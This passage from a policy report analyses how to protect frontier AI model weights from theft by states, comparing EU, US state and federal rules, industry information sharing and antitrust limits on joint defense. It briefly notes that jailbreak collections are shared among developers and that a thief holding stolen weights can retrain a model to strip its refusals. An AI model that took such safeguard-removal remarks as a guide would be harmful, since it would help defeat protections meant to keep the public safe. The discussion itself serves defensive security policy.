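|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The combined rule is never worse than either of the others, but it also costs the most.

The case for rule two is slightly stronger if a state attacks all three developers. If only the best model it steals matters to the state, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, its expected gain is 0.3 × V + 0.357 under rule one and 0.05 × V + 0.798 under rule two. Rule two is now better when V is above about 1.8.

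For ordinary uses, the released models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably similar enough that none is worth twice as much as another. An unreleased model that can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography could easily be worth more than twice as much as one that can't. But if all three models would give the same help to somebody making a biological weapon, the danger to the public depends on the chance that the state steals any of them. After one attack, that chance is 0.3 under rule one and 0.6 under rule two, even if the leader's model is worth four times as much to the state.

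### The rules so far

None of the main laws and proposals sets a security level, such as SL3, for frontier developers. Most let each company choose its own.

| Rule | Security level | Who checks | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each company names the attackers it will stop | The EU's AI Office | Models weaker than one that anybody can download |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each company describes its own practices | The state attorney general | Companies with revenue of $500 million a year or less |
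| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's | A new state office and the attorney general | Much the same as in California |
| US defense authorization act for 2026 | The Pentagon decides | The Pentagon, through its contracts | Developers that don't sell AI to the Pentagon |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None, and no mention of stolen weights | Auditors that each company hires | Anyone who didn't sign |
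| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Whatever suits the harm a theft would do | A government agency | Companies that are small or train smaller models |

### Europe's code and its exemption

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

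Each company that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker it means to keep out. The Dutch organization ALLAI (2025) explains that the measures a company needs depend on this goal and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A company that doesn't expect a state to attack it could therefore leave states out, and the AI Office would have to argue that it was wrong. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the Code a minimum standard of practice, but each company partly chooses how high that minimum is.

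Signing the Code of Practice is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. A more serious gap is that the Act regulates models placed on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which could be the model a state most wants to steal.

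The Code's security commitment doesn't apply if a model's "capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anybody can download, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An August 2025 version of METR's (2025) sample framework has the same exemption. The exemption is stricter than Google's clause about matching other developers, because neither a rival's poorly secured model nor a downloadable model that is only equally capable would qualify a developer for it.

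However, the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. Downloadable models lag further behind at hacking than on general tests, so a company's model could be slightly worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro on average and still be much better at breaking into networks. If the company claimed the exemption based on its model's average performance, it could stop protecting hacking capabilities that a state couldn't get for free. The AI Office could prevent this by exempting a model only when a downloadable one beats it at every dangerous capability.

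### State laws and defense contracts

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights and what thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), so the law allows tiers but doesn't require them. A company that promises little security can comply by providing little. Eleven of the 12 company policies that METR compared already covered the security of weights, so this part of the law mostly turned existing promises into legal duties.

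The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That would matter little to a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on better security, although the publicity might matter. The law also requires a company to tell the state's emergency services office about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the theft would probably not trigger this rule, at least until somebody got hurt. Under Europe's code, by contrast, a company should report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it.

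New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could eventually develop the expertise to question what companies write about their security.

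Both states apply these duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A young company that has raised billions but has nothing to sell yet would be exempt, even if its model is as good as OpenAI's.

The US defense authorization act for 2026 is the most likely of these rules to produce a real security standard. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including the weights, and to put them into contracts. The requirements must address theft, among other risks, and should focus on the most capable systems and build on existing programs such as CMMC. But they apply only to what the Pentagon buys, so a developer could meet them for the model it sells to the military and keep a stronger, unsold model on less secure servers.

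### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of controls: internal controls on models, a company team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems, but don't cover the theft of models by hackers.

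The accord had no dates at first. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each company commits to its own internal standards, so there could be six different minimums instead of a common one. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

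Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, though they attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. This matters more for theft than for most other risks, because both companies run cloud services where other developers keep their models. A state could steal OpenAI's weights from a Microsoft data center without breaching OpenAI's own offices.

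Nobody faces a penalty for breaking the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as keeping the United States on a self-regulatory path. The text does leave room for a law, saying "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If Congress did that, the auditors would be the most useful part to keep, but their audits would first have to cover the security of model weights.

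### Anthropic's proposal for a law

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, is the most detailed of these documents on theft. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded young companies that California's law misses.

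A covered developer would need a security program "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so the requirements would rise with risk, though there are no named tiers. The program would have to protect weights, research secrets and training systems from both outsiders and insiders. Developers would hire people to try to break in, then tell a government agency what kinds of weakness those people found and whether the developers had fixed them. Developers would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. Outside evaluators with special access to a model would need good security too, which is sensible given how contractors gained access to Mythos Preview.

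The main weakness is in the penalties. Anthropic proposes fining companies that skip required evaluations, fail to publish a framework, fail to report incidents or lie about what they do, but not companies with poor security. The agency could also act if an assessment found that a company's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but that wording fits a dangerous product better than an unreleased model on a poorly guarded server. A developer that honestly described bad security might therefore pay nothing, much like a defense contractor that honestly reports a terrible score. Congress could fix this by adding inadequate security to the list of violations and letting the agency define it.

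A law like this would also help Anthropic by requiring its competitors to do much of what it already does. That is a reason to check the details, but only a weak argument against the proposal.

### A floor too low to stop a state

Legislators may set a minimum standard that every company can already meet. Suppose the standard lowers a leading state's chance of stealing a model from 0.9 to 0.85 at each developer, which would hardly hinder the state. The standard may still be worth having if it cuts a criminal group's chance from 0.4 to 0.05, since a criminal might sell the model to anyone or publish it.

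A low minimum standard can also do some harm, because a company that would have gone further may decide that compliance is enough, and its lawyers may advise it to promise nothing beyond what the law requires. This risk is especially clear under SB 53, because a company that writes an ambitious framework can be fined for missing its own targets.

If the minimum standard is set high, though, the regulator may not enforce it. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hadn't fully reached SL3. A law that required SL4 immediately would put every frontier developer in breach. The regulator would then have to stop all their work or ignore the violations, and the Pentagon's experience with its 2017 clause suggests that it would ignore them.

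A better rule would set deadlines, such as SL3 within a year and SL4 by a fixed date for any model above a certain level of ability. A company that missed the deadline could keep its existing models but not train a stronger one. Since the deadline would be the same for everyone, no developer would have to move first and lose ground to the rest. Companies would still have to believe that the deadline would hold, and they might reasonably doubt it after watching the Pentagon suspend its own.

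### Costs for smaller companies

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. If SL4 cost $200 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million would spend 40 percent. A uniform rule could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

Smaller developers suspect the federal government of favoring their larger rivals. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and refused to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. A representative who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do this work publicly. Some parts of a security standard have to stay secret, but developers need to see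 the requirements in order to prepare for them.

Exempting small companies is a bad way to deal with model theft, though it is the usual approach. If a company with 200 employees has a model as good as Google's, it is probably the weakest link, and a state trying to steal such a model can use the exemption to find it. Thresholds based on company size make sense only because few small companies can afford to train such a model, which could change as training gets cheaper. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on a model's abilities.

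Governments could better help small developers by paying part of their security costs, as the theory of weakest-link goods recommends, or by letting them keep their weights in a secure data center run by someone else. A company that can't secure a dangerous model even with help probably shouldn't have one, because every additional holder is another target to protect.

### Defenses that fail together

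If every developer meets the standard by buying the same products, one flaw could expose them all to attack. This is a familiar worry in computer security, but it applies less to interchangeable models than one might expect.

Suppose a state attacks all three developers, each with a 0.3 chance of losing its weights. If their defenses fail independently, the chance that the state gets at least one model is 0.66, and the chance that it gets all three is under 0.03. If they all depend on one product that either holds or fails for all of them, both chances are 0.3. Shared defenses therefore make it far more likely that all three lose their weights, but less likely that the state gets anything. The second effect matters more when one model gives the state most of what it wants.

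The calculation assumes that the shared product is as hard to break as the separate ones. It might not be, because a flaw that opens three companies is worth more to an attacker, who will work harder to find it. If that effort raised the chance of failure above 0.66, the shared product would be worse even for interchangeable models. When each theft does separate harm, as with research secrets, the shared product is worse if it is even slightly easier to break.

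A regulator can avoid much of this by specifying which attackers a company must keep out and testing whether it does, while letting the company choose its security products. Europe's Code partly does this, since its Security Goal names attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code covers physical security and insiders as well as networks, so a company couldn't meet it by relying on one piece of software.

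### Developers abroad and downloadable models

An American law doesn't bind a developer in Beijing or Paris. If models became much harder to steal from American companies, a state could try to steal a good one from a developer elsewhere, or use a free one. European rules reach further in one respect, because they apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

For now, this objection has limited force against the United States. The three developers with the best models are American, so a federal law could cover nearly every model that is clearly better than those people can download. It would protect much less if a foreign company caught up and kept its model on poorly secured servers. Governments would then need an international agreement with inspections.

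Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model until it deletes the weights or makes them public, so it can end its security duties by publishing them. The EU limits this loophole by requiring the company to show that the model's other risks are acceptable. Anthropic's proposal would set a stronger limit by letting an agency block a release. A country that requires protection against theft but doesn't regulate publication could spend years raising its developers to SL4, and one of them could still publish an equally dangerous model.

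### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Rule two looked bad for equal models because it singled out the leading company. A rule based on capability would treat equally capable models alike. If the leader's model is dangerous enough that its risk must be held to 0.05, an equally capable model at another developer must meet the same limit, and the state's best chance falls to 0.05. Among comparable models, a capability tier is therefore a uniform floor. It differs from one only in that it requires less of companies with weaker models.

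Anthropic's proposal includes an optional safeguard under which the agency would hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". Its purpose is to prevent officials from favoring one company over another, but the same requirement also follows from the weakest-link argument.

Regulators should set the threshold for strong security well below the best model's score, so that close rivals fall on the same side of it. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 and Gemini 4 Argon 166 a month earlier. A threshold of 170 would have required strong security only at Anthropic, and a thief would have gone to OpenAI instead for a model about two months behind, whereas a threshold of 165 would have covered all three models. Regulators should also test for particular dangers, because an average score could put two models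 that are equally good at hacking in different tiers.

Most laws use computing power because it is easier to measure than ability, but it is a poor substitute. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI the way the US government certifies aircraft, warns that a computing threshold may fail to filter out safe models. It can also miss a dangerous model whose developer found a way to train it with less computing power. Using both measures would help. Computing power would determine which companies must run tests, and the test results would determine how much security they need.

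A company might test its model halfheartedly to stay below the threshold for stricter requirements. Independent evaluators would make this harder, but they would need access to the unreleased models that matter most, and each outsider with access is another person a spy could recruit.

Security also takes longer to build than a model takes to improve. A developer that finds in March that its new model needs SL4 can't reach SL4 by April, and a state could steal the weights in the meantime. Under Measure 4.1 of Europe's code, which METR quotes, companies must define at least one tier of risk that their model hasn't reached, so they at least have to think about the next one. *Certified Safe* goes further by proposing that, before training begins, the company estimate the model's capabilities and the regulator check that the matching security is already in place. If the model turned out much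 stronger than estimated, the company would have to pause training until its security caught up, and a weaker rule would benefit its rivals most during that pause.

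## Joint defense by developers and its antitrust limits

Developers can help one another without waiting for a law. They already share some warnings about attackers, and they could also pay for a weak rival's security or agree to hold back dangerous models. Under antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, sharing warnings is fairly safe, but agreeing to hold back models is very risky.

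### What developers share now

Most of the sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The second is threats, including who might attack, how, and what technical traces they leave. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

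According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Only some of this helps against the theft of model weights. A spy with a copy of the weights doesn't need jailbreaks, because they can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect distillation. Pooling information suits this problem because no single developer could see a whole campaign. But the cooperation seems to have been narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. He said they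 "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Neither SpaceX, which owns xAI, nor any startup is a member of the Forum. A small company with a very good model may need other developers' warnings the most, but a system limited to six large companies won't necessarily pass them on.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center modeled on the centers (ISACs) that banks, hospitals and other industries use to exchange warnings. In February 2026 an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no public sign that the center has opened since.

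In July the White House started a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information about software vulnerabilities that AI finds, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This should help power companies and banks more than it helps a developer looking for a spy in its own network.

A new center may not be necessary. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) advises the government to improve existing channels, which he thinks would be faster than building new institutions. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes a similar case for using existing ISACs. Meserole's organization and IT-ISAC both run such channels, so they have a stake in the question, but the 17 months that have passed without an AI center are some evidence that improving existing channels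 would be faster.

### Why companies hold information back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn studied the incentives in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, when two companies share what they learn, each one's security spending also protects the other, and each spends less. Total protection can rise or fall, but the companies can always get the protection they had before at a lower cost.

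Suppose two developers would each spend $200 million on security without sharing, and sharing gives each of them half the benefit of the other's spending. If both spend $133 million, each gets the equivalent of $200 million of protection. They save $67 million each, but their models are no harder to steal. Sharing alone may therefore do little for the public unless developers also have to meet a minimum standard that rises as security gets cheaper.

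Even the savings may not last, because each developer has a reason to free ride on the information the other shares. Gordon and his coauthors conclude that without some extra incentive to share, the companies will end up with too little security.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), which models two companies that compete for customers. In their model, a company that shares more security information has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. Sharing is also worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes. Frontier models mostly are close substitutes, which suggests that their developers have more to gain from sharing than companies in many other industries.

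Neither model includes an attacker who picks the easiest target, and such an attacker gives a developer another reason to withhold information about flaws. In the earlier example, a state could steal from A with probability 0.6, from B with 0.5 and from C with 0.7, so it attacked C. If A tells C about a flaw and C's probability drops to 0.5, the state attacks A instead. The overall risk falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but A's own risk rises from zero to 0.6. If a theft would cost A $1 billion, warning C raises A's expected loss from zero to $600 million.

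This is an extreme case. If the state tries to attack all three developers anyway, A's warning doesn't make an attack on A more likely, and A may get a useful warning from C later. But the case does suggest that developers will share information more readily about attackers who target everyone, as the distillers did, than about weaknesses that only a rival has.

Companies also worry that sharing a report of a break-in could embarrass them or reveal secrets. The report can reach customers, investors or a regulator, and its technical details can show how a developer organizes its research. The lawyers who worry about antitrust may share these concerns. The Just Security article calls antitrust fear a central reason for the lack of cooperation, based on the companies' public statements, private remarks by their employees, and Meserole's testimony. These sources are decent evidence that lawyers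 are refusing to approve sharing, but weaker evidence that the companies would share much more with their lawyers' approval.

### How well sharing centers work

Banks set up a center for sharing threat information in 1999 and many other industries followed, but little good evidence shows how many break-ins these centers prevent. Members may have had better security than other companies to begin with, and it is hard to count breaches that didn't happen because of a warning.

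The amount of information shared is easier to measure, and it can fall quickly. The US government runs an automated system through which companies and agencies exchange technical indicators of cyberattacks. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. A six-member forum could likewise lose most of its value if its best-informed member withdrew.

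*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) gives a better reason to pool information. It compared the threat indicators that two leading security companies sold to their customers. For 22 hacking groups that both companies tracked, the two lists overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 percent on average. When an indicator appeared on both lists, one company typically listed it about a month after the other.

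The small overlap means each company saw things the other missed, which is when pooling helps most. But it also suggests that even a combined list would miss a lot. If a warning takes a month to reach the next developer, a state attacker may already have the weights.

### What US law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement hurts competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. A private plaintiff who wins gets three times its losses, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

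A safety motive does little to protect an agreement that limits competition. In the Professional Engineers case of 1978, an engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may also prevent agencies from making that trade-off for AI.

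Exchanging warnings rarely requires such a defense, since it doesn't raise prices or keep products off the market. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They distinguished technical details about attacks from information about prices or business plans. But the statement doesn't prevent lawsuits by private plaintiffs or claims under state law, as Just Security notes.

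Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of cost information, customer lists or competitive plans.

Just Security argues that the 2015 Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI. That seems right for dangerous capabilities but too broad for theft. A foreign service breaking into a developer's servers to copy weights is an ordinary cybersecurity threat, even though the stolen file is unusual. Distillation is harder to fit under the Act, which excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Lawyers could dispute whether a campaign using thousands of fake accounts goes beyond such a violation.

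The Act was in force on December 5, 2026, but only under a stopgap budget law that extended it to December 11. It had lapsed twice before (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to use the annual defense bill to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

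If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared before the deadline will stay protected. New sharing would probably still be legal in most cases, but cautious lawyers would have less to rely on. They already lost one source of guidance in December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, without offering a draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

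### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can remove much of this uncertainty by giving companies a defense against antitrust suits when they stay within a "voluntary agreement". The government can invite companies to make one if the president finds that conditions may threaten the national defense. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records.

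In 2020 the emergency agency FEMA used this power to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate the supply of masks and other medical goods. A similar agreement could let AI developers set a common date for reaching SL4, or pay into a fund for a weaker rival. No such agreement seems to exist, and one would be slow to arrange, since FEMA's took effect about five months after the national emergency began. But it would need no new law, and the government's presence would make it harder for the companies to use security as an excuse for collusion.

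### The European Union

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the restriction and reach consumers. Companies generally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages companies to share threat information voluntarily, but they must still comply with competition law.

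In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had avoided competing to clean better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on SL3 as a minimum, but not as a maximum.

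### Joint arrangements from safest to riskiest

The table gives a rough ranking under US law. The details of an arrangement could easily move it up or down.

| Arrangement | Legal position | Effect on the weakest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing signs of attack | Exempt while the 2015 Act lasts, and probably lawful without it | Mainly better detection |
| Common technical standards | Usually lawful if open and voluntary | Helps only if it adopts them |
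| Joint security research | Rule of reason, with lower damages for registered projects | Makes strong protection cheaper |
| Mutual audits | Probably lawful if rivals don't see business secrets | Finds gaps but doesn't fix them |
| A pooled fund | Uncertain, though the 2015 Act covers some kinds of help | Raises its protection directly |
| Refusing business below a standard | Possibly an illegal boycott | Forces it to improve or leave |
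| Agreeing to delay models | Possibly illegal per se | No added protection, but more time to build it |

Technical standards raise antitrust concerns when competitors use them to exclude another company. A standard that specifies which attackers a developer must stop is legally safer than one that requires a particular chip, especially if a member of the group setting the standard sells that chip. Smaller developers should also have a say in writing the standard.

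For joint research, companies can notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A successful antitrust plaintiff can then recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. According to Just Security, this process is too formal for the quick exchanges between researchers that AI security often needs. But it should suit a planned project, such as designing a server that won't release weights even to the engineers who maintain it.

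Audits would let developers check whether their rivals are keeping a promise, which matters because groups in laboratory experiments did better when members could see everyone's effort. But audits also create a legal problem, because an auditor learns what a company is building and when it might be ready. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI, they would bring that knowledge back to Google. An independent auditor who told rivals only whether each company had passed would avoid most of this problem.

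A pooled fund is the most direct way for companies to help the least protected one. Under the 2015 Act, a stronger developer could lend engineers to a weaker one to prevent or investigate an intrusion. It is less clear whether the Act covers a general payment toward better data centers. An outside administrator would have to collect the cost figures for the improvements, because competitors shouldn't exchange them. Payments for guards and monitoring are easy to defend under antitrust law, but the fund would have to avoid attaching commercial conditions, such as an agreement to stay out of a market.

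Refusing to do business with a developer that doesn't want to improve would put more pressure on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power, so they could agree to cut off any AI company below SL3. In a similar 1961 Supreme Court case, gas companies refused to supply customers whose burners lacked an industry association's seal of approval. A burner manufacturer sued, alleging that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors, and the Court let the suit proceed. In a 1985 case, the Court indicated that boycotts are most likely to be illegal per se when the group controls something a competitor needs. Computing power is an obvious example for an AI company.

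Each cloud company could set such a requirement alone with much less antitrust risk, because the law is mainly concerned with agreements between companies. Some prime contractors similarly began demanding Level 2 certificates from their suppliers. However, a developer turned away by one cloud company could go to another with lower requirements, so separate rules would work only if most of the large providers adopted them.

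An agreement to delay models carries antitrust risk because it keeps products off the market, much as a cartel does. Its effect on security depends on what the developers delay. If a developer finishes training a model but waits to sell it, distillers can't query it, but a spy can still copy the weights from the developer's servers. Only a delay in training would give a developer with weak security time to strengthen its defenses before it has a more valuable model that could be stolen.

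The weakest-link argument applies to distillation too. As Just Security points out, limiting the release of one model achieves little unless developers with comparable models do the same.

### The proposed exemption for AI

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would settle several of these questions. The risks it covers include theft and distillation for the benefit of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and it explicitly includes the copying of weights. Companies could share information or "assistance" to reduce those risks. Assistance would include software, hardware, staff "and other resources", which should be broad enough to cover a pooled fund.

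A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be hard, since a company that delays a model along with its rivals also avoids losing customers to them. The government could block an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would stay secret, so the public might never learn of an agreement.

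The bill's protection for sharing and assistance wouldn't cover boycotts. That exclusion doesn't mention the clause on delays, which also protects agreements "otherwise limiting" the use or training of AI. Cloud companies might argue that cutting off a badly protected developer is one such agreement. Congress should say whether it means to allow such a cutoff, because the target would probably be a smaller competitor.

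Much of the opposition is to coordinated slowdowns. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). When AI companies asked for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

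The critics of a broad exemption have a point, because a few rich companies that control the timing of new models could use that control to protect their profits as easily as to protect the public. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed any exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

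These objections apply much less to lending engineers to a rival or telling it about an intruder. Congress could pass the bill's protection for sharing and assistance without the clause on delays, which would cover the arrangements most likely to help a weak developer that is willing to improve. If a weak developer is unwilling, the other companies' safest course is to ask the government for a binding minimum standard, since antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for lobbying together.
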